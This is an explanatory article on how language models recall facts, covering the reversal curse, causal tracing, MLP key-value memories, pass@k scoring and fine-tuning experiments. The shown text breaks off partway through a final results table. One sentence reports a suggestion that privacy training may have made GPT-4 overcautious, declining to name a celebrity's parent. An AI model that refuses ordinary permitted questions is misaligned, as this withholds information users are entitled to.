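# How Reasoning Order Changes What Facts a Language Model Can Access

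## What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state many facts without searching for them. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike retrieval from a database, a model's recall of a fact depends on order. A model may give a fact when the question runs in one direction and miss it when the question is reversed, but then give it after writing a few lines of related text.

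In the standard example, reported in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A later survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), gives the second reply as "I'm sorry, I don't have that information." GPT-4 can reverse the fact when the prompt states it in one direction, so the failure was not one of logic. Newer models mostly answer the question about the son correctly, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, points out that people discussed the example widely online after September 2023, so later training data contains the direction that used to be rare.

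A wrong answer alone does not show that a fact is absent from the model. GPT-4 may have answered as it did because it lacks the fact, or because its weights hold the fact but the question failed to bring it out. It may also be able to produce the name but decline to, since Berglund and colleagues allow that privacy training may have made it overcautious about people's parents. The right repair depends on the cause. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a fact that is present but out of reach calls for better ways of using what the model already has.

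### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one token.

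The network's computation depends on its weights, the parameters mentioned above. A large model has many billions of them. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample dialogues that turn a text predictor into an assistant or, in many experiments on factual knowledge, sentences about invented people.

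A language model predicts each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but it doesn't directly raise the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

Inside the network, every token position has its own vector, a list of numbers that starts out representing the token and its place in the text. The network's layers, often several dozen of them, then add to this vector one after another. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, leaving out some details of scaling, as

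hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where hᵢˡ is the vector at position i after layer l, aᵢˡ is what attention adds and fᵢˡ is what the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) adds. Attention moves information between positions. At each position it weighs up the vectors there and at earlier positions, and copies in a mixture of what they contain. It cannot read anything further right. The MLP block works on one position at a time. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, MLP blocks often do the work of retrieving facts, while attention mostly carries and combines information. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

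As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses, the residual stream is the only channel through which these components communicate. Suppose a layer near the top identifies the singer in question as Stevie Wonder. A layer near the bottom, which might store facts about his family, has already run and cannot use the result. It cannot use the result at later positions either, because each layer reads only what the layers below it have written. But if the model writes "Stevie Wonder" out as text, the name enters the bottom of the next forward pass as input, and every layer can use it.

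A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. A user can ask for one in the prompt, and developers now train many models to produce one without being asked, in what they call a thinking mode.

### Four kinds of order

"Order" covers four different things in this research, and evidence about one easily passes for evidence about another.

Training text can state a fact in either order. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, and some of their documents put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Both sentences link a person to a work, but a model that reads from left to right is trained to produce the work after the name in the first sentence and the name after the work in the second.

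A question has a direction only relative to such a text. "Who is Daphne Barrington?" follows the order of the document about her, while "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" reverses it. The direction depends on which entity the question supplies, and the wording of the relation can be misleading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses the example "A is the father of B". "Who is the son of A?" runs forward even though it replaces "father" with "son", because it supplies A and asks for B. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the original word but runs in reverse, because it supplies B and asks for A.

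A third kind of order appears when a question needs several facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". One way to answer is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, then recall that his mother is Lula. If the model has to answer immediately, both lookups must happen inside its layers, and the first must finish early enough for the second to use its result. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

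Finally, the order of the written output can affect whether a model produces a fact. *Thinking to recall*, a Google Research blog post by Gekhman and Herzig (2026), describes a model that fails to name the tenth king of Nepal when it answers straight away. Given the same question with its thinking mode on, the model first lists the nine earlier kings and then gets the tenth right, though its weights have not changed.

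Someone testing a model can vary the direction of the question and what the model writes before it answers. The order of the layers is the same for every question, and the tester cannot change the training text. For commercial models, outsiders seldom know what that text contained. Berglund and colleagues therefore call their conclusions about real celebrities tentative. They suppose that the internet more often names the star before the parent, which is plausible, but they could not check GPT-4's training data.

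### Facts, hops, encoding and recall

A fact here is a statement that relates a subject to an object, such as "Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk". Calderon and colleagues define the subject as whichever entity comes first in the source text, regardless of grammar. The answer to a direct question is the object, as in "Where did Oasis play its first show?" The answer to a reverse question is the subject, as in "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk?" The source texts are Wikipedia articles, which most models were probably trained on. Other pages may well mention the club before the band, so for real facts, "reverse" means against the order in one known text, and only probably against the order in everything the model was trained on.

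A hop is one fact lookup in a chain. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The two-hop question asks for mother(singer(Superstition)). Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the answer to the first lookup and the subject of the second, and the prompt never names him. To keep the functions well defined, Yang and colleagues use only relations with a single object or one that is much better known than the rest. A bridge can also be a number. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The bridge is 86, and the element is radon.

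What people loosely call knowing can be divided into encoding and recall. A model encodes a fact if it can complete the fact in a context like the one where it learned it. For example, when given the article on Oasis up to just before the name of the club, it supplies "the Boardwalk". Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not include the training context.

Calderon and colleagues turn this into a test that is deliberately stricter for knowing a fact than for encoding it. To count as encoding a fact, a model must succeed on at least one task that recreates the original context, but to count as knowing it, the model must succeed on every question in a set that covers different wordings and both directions. A model succeeds on a task or question if more than half of its answers are right, excluding any that a grader can't mark as right or wrong.

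By that standard, GPT-4 did not know who Tom Cruise's mother was, even though it could name her when asked. The standard is probably too strict for everyday purposes, but it separates the claim that a model has encoded a fact from the claim that it knows the fact, and the two need different evidence. Reliable success in one context is good evidence of encoding, unless the model could have guessed or inferred the fact. Failures cannot establish that a fact is not encoded, because the model might have succeeded in another context. The distinction matters in practice because, in the same work, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts but could not recall a good share of them.

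### How many tries a model gets

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how we choose to sample its answers. A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. With random sampling, a model asked the same question ten times may answer correctly twice.

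The usual way to handle this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to estimate it when they were measuring how often a model wrote working programs, and studies of factual recall have borrowed the method. Draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

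pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With several questions, the score is the average over them.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five answers from the ten, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them use only the eight wrong answers. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

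If two of ten answers are right, the chance that five drawn from those ten include at least one right answer is about 0.78. Using a fixed success rate of 0.2 for each draw gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, which is too low. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025), a blog post, explains that the five answers are drawn without replacement. The chance that all five are wrong is therefore 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or about 0.22, whereas keeping the chance at 8/10 for every draw gives 0.33.

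The deeper problem is that 0.2 is only an estimate of the model's true rate, and errors in the estimate do not cancel out once the shortcut raises it to a power. With the true rate, the shortcut would be exact, since fresh answers from a model are independent of each other. Suppose a model is right half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a tester draws two answers. A quarter of the time both are wrong and the formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0; otherwise it gives 1. Its average is 0.75, the true value. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which averages 0.625.

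Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on how many tries it gets. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each celebrity question ten times and counted one correct answer as success. A model that answers correctly twice in ten tries passes that test but fails the majority rule of Calderon and colleagues. Both rules are reasonable. The majority rule is closer to what a user will experience, while pass@k, which requires only one correct answer in k tries, is closer to measuring whether the model can reach the answer at all when k is large. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure the latter in *Thinking to Recall*, so they drew up to 100 answers per question, with thinking on and off in the same model.

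A pass@k score is hard to interpret as a measure of what a model can recall unless k and the temperature are known. Even with 100 tries, the score can be too low or too high. If a model produces the right answer once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and the score will be zero. But if a model is asked on which day of the month somebody was born and picks at random from 31, its pass@100 is about 96%. To limit the effect of lucky guesses, Gekhman and colleagues chose some of their questions from relations with many possible answers. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because extra tries help only if the answers vary.

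This discussion starts with how a model looks up a single fact. It then covers tests that query one fact in both directions, tests that distinguish a missing fact from a failed recall, and tests of whether a model can chain facts without writing anything down. Written reasoning and content-free tokens come later because they change what a model can recall, and an audit has to account for all of these.

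## How a model looks up a single fact

Suppose a model reads "Beats Music is owned by" and must predict "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the lookup in three steps. MLP blocks in the early layers add attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject's name. Attention then passes the relation, ownership, to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. In later layers, attention at the last position extracts from the subject's vector the attribute that fits the relation.

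The vector at "Music" cannot depend on "is owned by", because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The early layers therefore cannot retrieve only the owner. They add many attributes to the vector, and later layers select the owner at another position.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked this out on two open models, GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters). Researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer models, with mixed results.

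### Causal tracing

The account grew out of an experiment that Meng, Bau and colleagues ran to find out which internal vectors a correct answer depends on (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They used a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run and checks whether the output changes.

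Their version, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single clean vector, at one position and one layer. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of that vector:

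IE = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. This early site was a new finding, whereas large effects in the last layers at the last position, just before the output, were expected. When Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLP blocks add at the early site, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and output its memorized properties.

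### MLP blocks as key-value memories

That proposal built on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. "Feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP block. Leaving out constant terms, they write it as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector at one token position, K and V are the block's two weight matrices, and kᵢ and vᵢ are their i-th rows. The product x · kᵢ is a number that is large when x points in a similar direction to the key kᵢ. In the simplest case, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each key that matches the input contributes its value vᵢ in proportion to the match, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula with the constants omitted here, so this interpretation is still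 in use.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, collected the 25 training passages that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Passages matching lower-layer keys often just ended in the same word, while those matching upper-layer keys tended to share a subject, such as television shows.

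The output depends on many rows of these matrices together, so a single row does not work like a database record. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that scored highest in the whole block's output was not the top-scoring token for any single value in it.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated the whole second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v, so that Wk ≈ v. The key is the pattern of activations that the subject's name produces inside the block. To test the idea, they wrote false facts into the model. They computed k for a subject, searched for a v that would make the model give the new answer, and changed W just enough that Wk = v. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Across 7,500 such edits, the model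 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 96% of reworded prompts, which suggests that the edits changed more than the response to one sentence.

### Testing the three steps

Causal tracing shows where restoring a vector brings back the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how information travels from there to the output. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the network to see which parts the model needed to produce the answer.

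To study the enrichment step, the researchers examined the subject's vector with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion, from vector to vocabulary scores, to a vector from an earlier layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with only 4% for the average of the name's raw input vectors. Switching off ten consecutive MLP blocks in the early layers cut the share of such tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, whose vectors may not yet be in a form that suits the final conversion.

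To trace how the relation reaches the last position, researchers blocked that position from reading particular earlier positions over a window of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject's name, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name itself lowered it by up to 60%, but this drop came from blocking later layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and information about the subject afterwards.

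To test the extraction step, researchers applied the logit lens to what attention added at the last position in each layer and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was the answer in at least one layer for 68% of prompts. The same test on MLP blocks at the last position gave 31%. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention was not simply copying that vector's strongest token.

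They also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. When they gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, from before the MLP blocks had enriched it, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early versions of the other words' vectors lowered the rate less. This is good evidence that extraction depends on enrichment, but there may be other routes, because at least half of the extractions still succeeded.

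Attention may store some facts as well as move them. Each layer's attention is made up of units called heads. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute.

### Several weak signals add up

The three steps suggest that the model finds the subject and then picks out one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They split its output scores into the contributions of individual components. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution to the score of "Italy":

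- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP blocks at the last position also raise the scores of many countries.

Most of these contributions would not be enough alone. The model outputs "Italy" because it is the token that nearly all of them promote. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is even, one point if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. The total is positive only if the number passes both tests, so 6 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9, which each pass one, score −0.5.

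Subject heads often contribute attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, so the balance between the four mechanisms may differ for other facts. If the additive account is right, it would explain why models commonly name a plausible but wrong country. The relation still favours countries when the subject's contribution is weak. An answer of the right type would then be evidence that the model has processed the relation, but not that it has retrieved the fact about the subject.

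### Newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In GPT and Meta's Llama models, the effect appeared mostly at the early MLP site. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention at the subject's last token also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

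Their evidence is mixed. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, holding the most important attention layer at its corrupted values reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Early attention looked essential only when they set its output to zero over five consecutive layers. That result may have a simpler explanation, because only attention can bring "Beats" to the position of "Music". Without it, the model may fail to identify the subject at all, wherever its facts are stored.

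The early MLP site does not seem to depend on left-to-right training. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it in LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

The order of the later steps has held up better than the details of storage. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this order in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by swapping vectors between prompts at the last position. Suppose a model is completing a prompt about the capital of France. If inserting the vector from a prompt about the language of France makes it answer "French", that vector already determines the relation. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan makes it answer "Tokyo", the vector also determines the entity. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, relation swaps became reliable at layer 10 and entity swaps at layer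 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers.

The two kinds of information are also separable. In tests such as moving a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France, the models gave the equivalent of "French" 79% to 86% of the time at each model's best layer, and the equivalent of "Japanese" at most 11% of the time. The entity was already available in much earlier layers at its own position. Swapping the vector at the country's name in the early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while swaps at the last position in those layers almost never did.

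Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using what each attention head added just before the second entity. It was right about 90% of the time. When they kept only what the heads had drawn from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the signal about the relation comes from other words. The classifier's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

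The largest model in these recent tests has 14 billion parameters. The largest that *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) lists among those traced by Meng and colleagues is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Outsiders cannot run such interventions on leading commercial models because the weights are not public. It is reasonable to guess that those models look up facts in the same way, but this is an extrapolation from the models tested.

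### Does tracing show where a fact is stored?

A vector at layer 15 contains everything the layers below have added to it. Restoring it can bring back the answer even if layer 15 itself contributed nothing, so causal tracing shows where information is during a run, not where the weights store it. Meng and colleagues seemed to show that the weights near the traced site store the fact, since editing those weights changed it.

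Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits in the early-to-middle layers worked even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored at that spot. They still accept the tracing evidence that the subject's last token is important.

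Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. They froze the subject's vector at one layer, fed it to all higher layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. That layer was on average around 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then searched for layers they could bypass. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they filled the bypassed layers with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked that the answer stayed "German".

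Most facts needed several layers, which were often not consecutive. In Llama, 33% of the paths skipped at least one layer, and in Qwen 79% did. For about four facts in five, the search also found a second, usually deeper set of layers that could retrieve the fact. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. Their results do show that no single layer is enough for most facts. The second paths may not matter in practice, since the model may never use them unless someone interferes with the first.

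The location of a fact can also change with the wording. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified "knowledge neurons", the individual MLP units that seem most responsible for an answer, for several phrasings of each fact. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had largely different neurons from one phrasing to the next by all three methods they used. Some of this may be noise in the methods, because even among the facts they classed as consistent, fewer than a fifth of the neurons turned up under more than one phrasing. Their erasure test is more persuasive. When they disabled the neurons found for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact, the erasure success score was 0.34 for that phrasing but only 0.04 for the others. A model may therefore rely on partly different weights to recall the same fact under different wordings.

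### Why the direction of the question matters

These disputes concern which weights take part, but in every version the lookup starts from the entity in the prompt. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" produces a key for Beats Music, which retrieves values that favour "Apple". "Apple is the owner of" produces a key for Apple, which retrieves Beats Music only if training has also stored an association from Apple to Beats Music.

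The formula for the MLP block shows why the first association does not help. The block compares its input x with the keys kᵢ and uses the values vᵢ only afterwards. To run the lookup backwards, it would have to compare x with the values and return the matching keys, which it cannot do. As a result, when Meng and colleagues edited "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" stayed the same, and they needed a second edit to change it.

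Word order within the prompt matters much less. "The owner of Beats Music is" puts the relation first but still supplies Beats Music, so it uses the same key. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that in both arrangements, information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject did. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong difference between the two arrangements, though they had few prompts with the subject first.

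Chughtai and colleagues argue that one-way lookup partly explains the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to get from B to A. They add that most modern models use separate weights for reading and producing a name, so learning to output "Apple" doesn't necessarily improve the vector the model forms when it reads "Apple". They rightly call this evidence indirect, because the experiments on this circuit mostly used prompts that the models could already complete, and so only show successful recall in one direction. To show that the other direction fails, researchers have to teach a model a fact in one order and ask for it in the other.

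## Testing a fact in both directions

Berglund and colleagues ran that experiment in 2023. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. For 30 facts, including the one about the film director Daphne Barrington, every training sentence put the name first. For another 30, every sentence put the description first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

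They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on these documents, then tested the facts that had appeared in only one order. The test prompts were new to the models, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest model scored as follows:

| Order in training | Question follows that order | Question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

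The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. This difficulty doesn't explain the zeros, since random guesses among the 30 correct names would have scored about 3%.

A model can score zero and still have partly learned a fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name, given its description, with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They did this in 12 runs, three for each of four model sizes. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random name (closer to zero means more likely).

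More data did not help. After training on 100 facts per group, with 100 wordings of each, the smallest GPT-3 model correctly answered 99.9% of direct questions about the description-first facts and none of the reverse ones. The effect also appeared when Llama-1 models learned instructions instead of biographies. They correctly answered more than 80% of held-out questions when the instructions put the question before its answer, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

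In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the celebrity test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the likelihood of the correct name with those of three other names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because, whatever the description, it always gave a higher likelihood to names it had learned to output during training. A comparison with random names is therefore fair only if the model was trained equally to output all of them.

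### Putting the fact in the prompt

Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three solved examples, then a sentence stating a fact in one order and a question in the reverse order. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.7% in one of them.

That prompt is easy because the answer is directly above the question, so the model can succeed by copying the nearest name. Lampinen and colleagues tested a harder version by putting the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, so that Gemini 1.5 Flash had to find the right person among many. It still answered almost every reverse question correctly.

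Attention explains the difference. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the film title comes after the name, so attention can carry the name into the vectors at the title. When the question repeats the title, attention can match it to the earlier occurrence and bring the name to the position where the model must answer. If the fact is only in the weights, there is no earlier occurrence to match, so the model can recall the fact only in the direction it was trained on.

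A model that answers correctly when the prompt states the fact can interpret the question, reverse the relation and write the name. If it fails when that statement is removed, the problem is in retrieving the fact from its weights. This control cannot show whether the weights hold any link from the title to the name.

### Real celebrities

For their test on real people, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs.

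These two percentages cover different sets of questions. The 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the celebrity's parent correctly. Of all the parent questions, GPT-4 got about 26% right in both directions.

Selecting the pairs this way exaggerates the gap. If a model answers unreliably in both directions, choosing only the pairs it got right in one direction guarantees a perfect score in that direction and an imperfect one in the other. A fairer test would take the pairs from an outside source and ask the model both questions about each pair.

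The reverse question asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent, so a correct answer could be a brother or sister of the celebrity. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by requiring only one success in ten tries. But their prompt also told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, which could have lowered its score. Privacy training cannot explain the whole gap, because Llama-1 base models, which had none, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

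### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted their results on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, under the title *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. One commenter suspected that the invented-celebrity result came from fine-tuning, because a strong model has already learned that a name like Daphne Barrington belongs to nobody in particular, and a short round of fine-tuning has to overcome that. The commenter predicted that the order of the facts would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if they were part of pretraining.

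In reply, Berglund and colleagues pointed to the results on celebrity parents and to a study of pretrained models by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much adding a text to the training data would change the probability of a given output. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

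One prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff". Texts that put the office before the name had a high estimated influence on this answer, even when their wording differed from the prompt's, while texts that put the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first texts left their influence unchanged, which suggests that they only made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely and did not link it to Astrobia. Real facts gave similar patterns.

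Translation showed the same effect. The texts with the most influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation mostly had the English first. In one example, putting the Mandarin first cut the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

This is good but indirect evidence that the order effect is not limited to fine-tuning. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues accept that models might learn to reverse facts through processes the method misses.

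Models trained from scratch provide a more direct test because earlier training can't affect the result. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, small GPT-2-style models learned about invented families and did far worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a model from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities, nearly all of them in both orders. Despite this ample evidence that the relations could be reversed, the model's reverse accuracy was near zero on 200 facts it had seen in only one order. Standard fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 3 4B on three other datasets gave the same result.

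The commenter's prediction therefore looks wrong, at least for ordinary next-token training on facts that appear in one order. With different training data, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised reverse accuracy in a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

Related facts can also help a model answer reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a hierarchy of 110 categories, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, and the model did better than chance on reversed facts. They suggest that a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might infer that eagles are birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. Correct answers to reversed questions about the real world may also come from related facts.

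### Rare names and the meaning of "is"

Another weakness of the Tom Cruise example is that his mother goes by more than one name. In the LessWrong discussion, Berglund and colleagues agreed that they had chosen the example badly. His mother is also much less famous than Cruise, so the direct question starts from a famous name and the reverse question from an obscure one. One commenter noted that "Tom Cruise" obviously refers to the actor, but "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could be any of several people, none of them famous.

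This is a fair objection to the celebrity test, where fame and direction change together. It does not explain the fine-tuning results, because those names were all invented and the failure appeared whether the name or the description came first. Putting a famous name in the question does not always make it easier either, though the evidence for this is a single anecdote. Another commenter asked ChatGPT what work the physicist Ed Witten won a Fields Medal for in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When the commenter asked who won the medal in 1990, it included him.

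Someone else fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise and reported that it could then name him from the description, although the same method failed with the invented name Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund and colleagues replied that training on a single name may make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often in general, which could be tested by also asking about unrelated descriptions. They had already run a similar check on Llama-7b with one invented person, and the name was about equally likely after the correct description and after descriptions of other people.

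Each invented description was meant to fit only one person, so reversing it should be valid, whereas "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". If the only problem were uncertainty about whether the sentence could be reversed, the model should still have given the correct name a somewhat higher probability than a random one, and it did not. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also found the gap for relations such as "friend" and "spouse", which hold in both directions. The gap was about as large as for "father" and "son", so the order of the names seems to matter more than the meaning of the relation.

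### Multiple-choice questions

A model that cannot produce a name may still pick it from a list. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities and asked each question both with and without four answer options. The results for Llama 3 8B are typical:

| Order in training | Question supplies | Score without options | Accuracy with four options |
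|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

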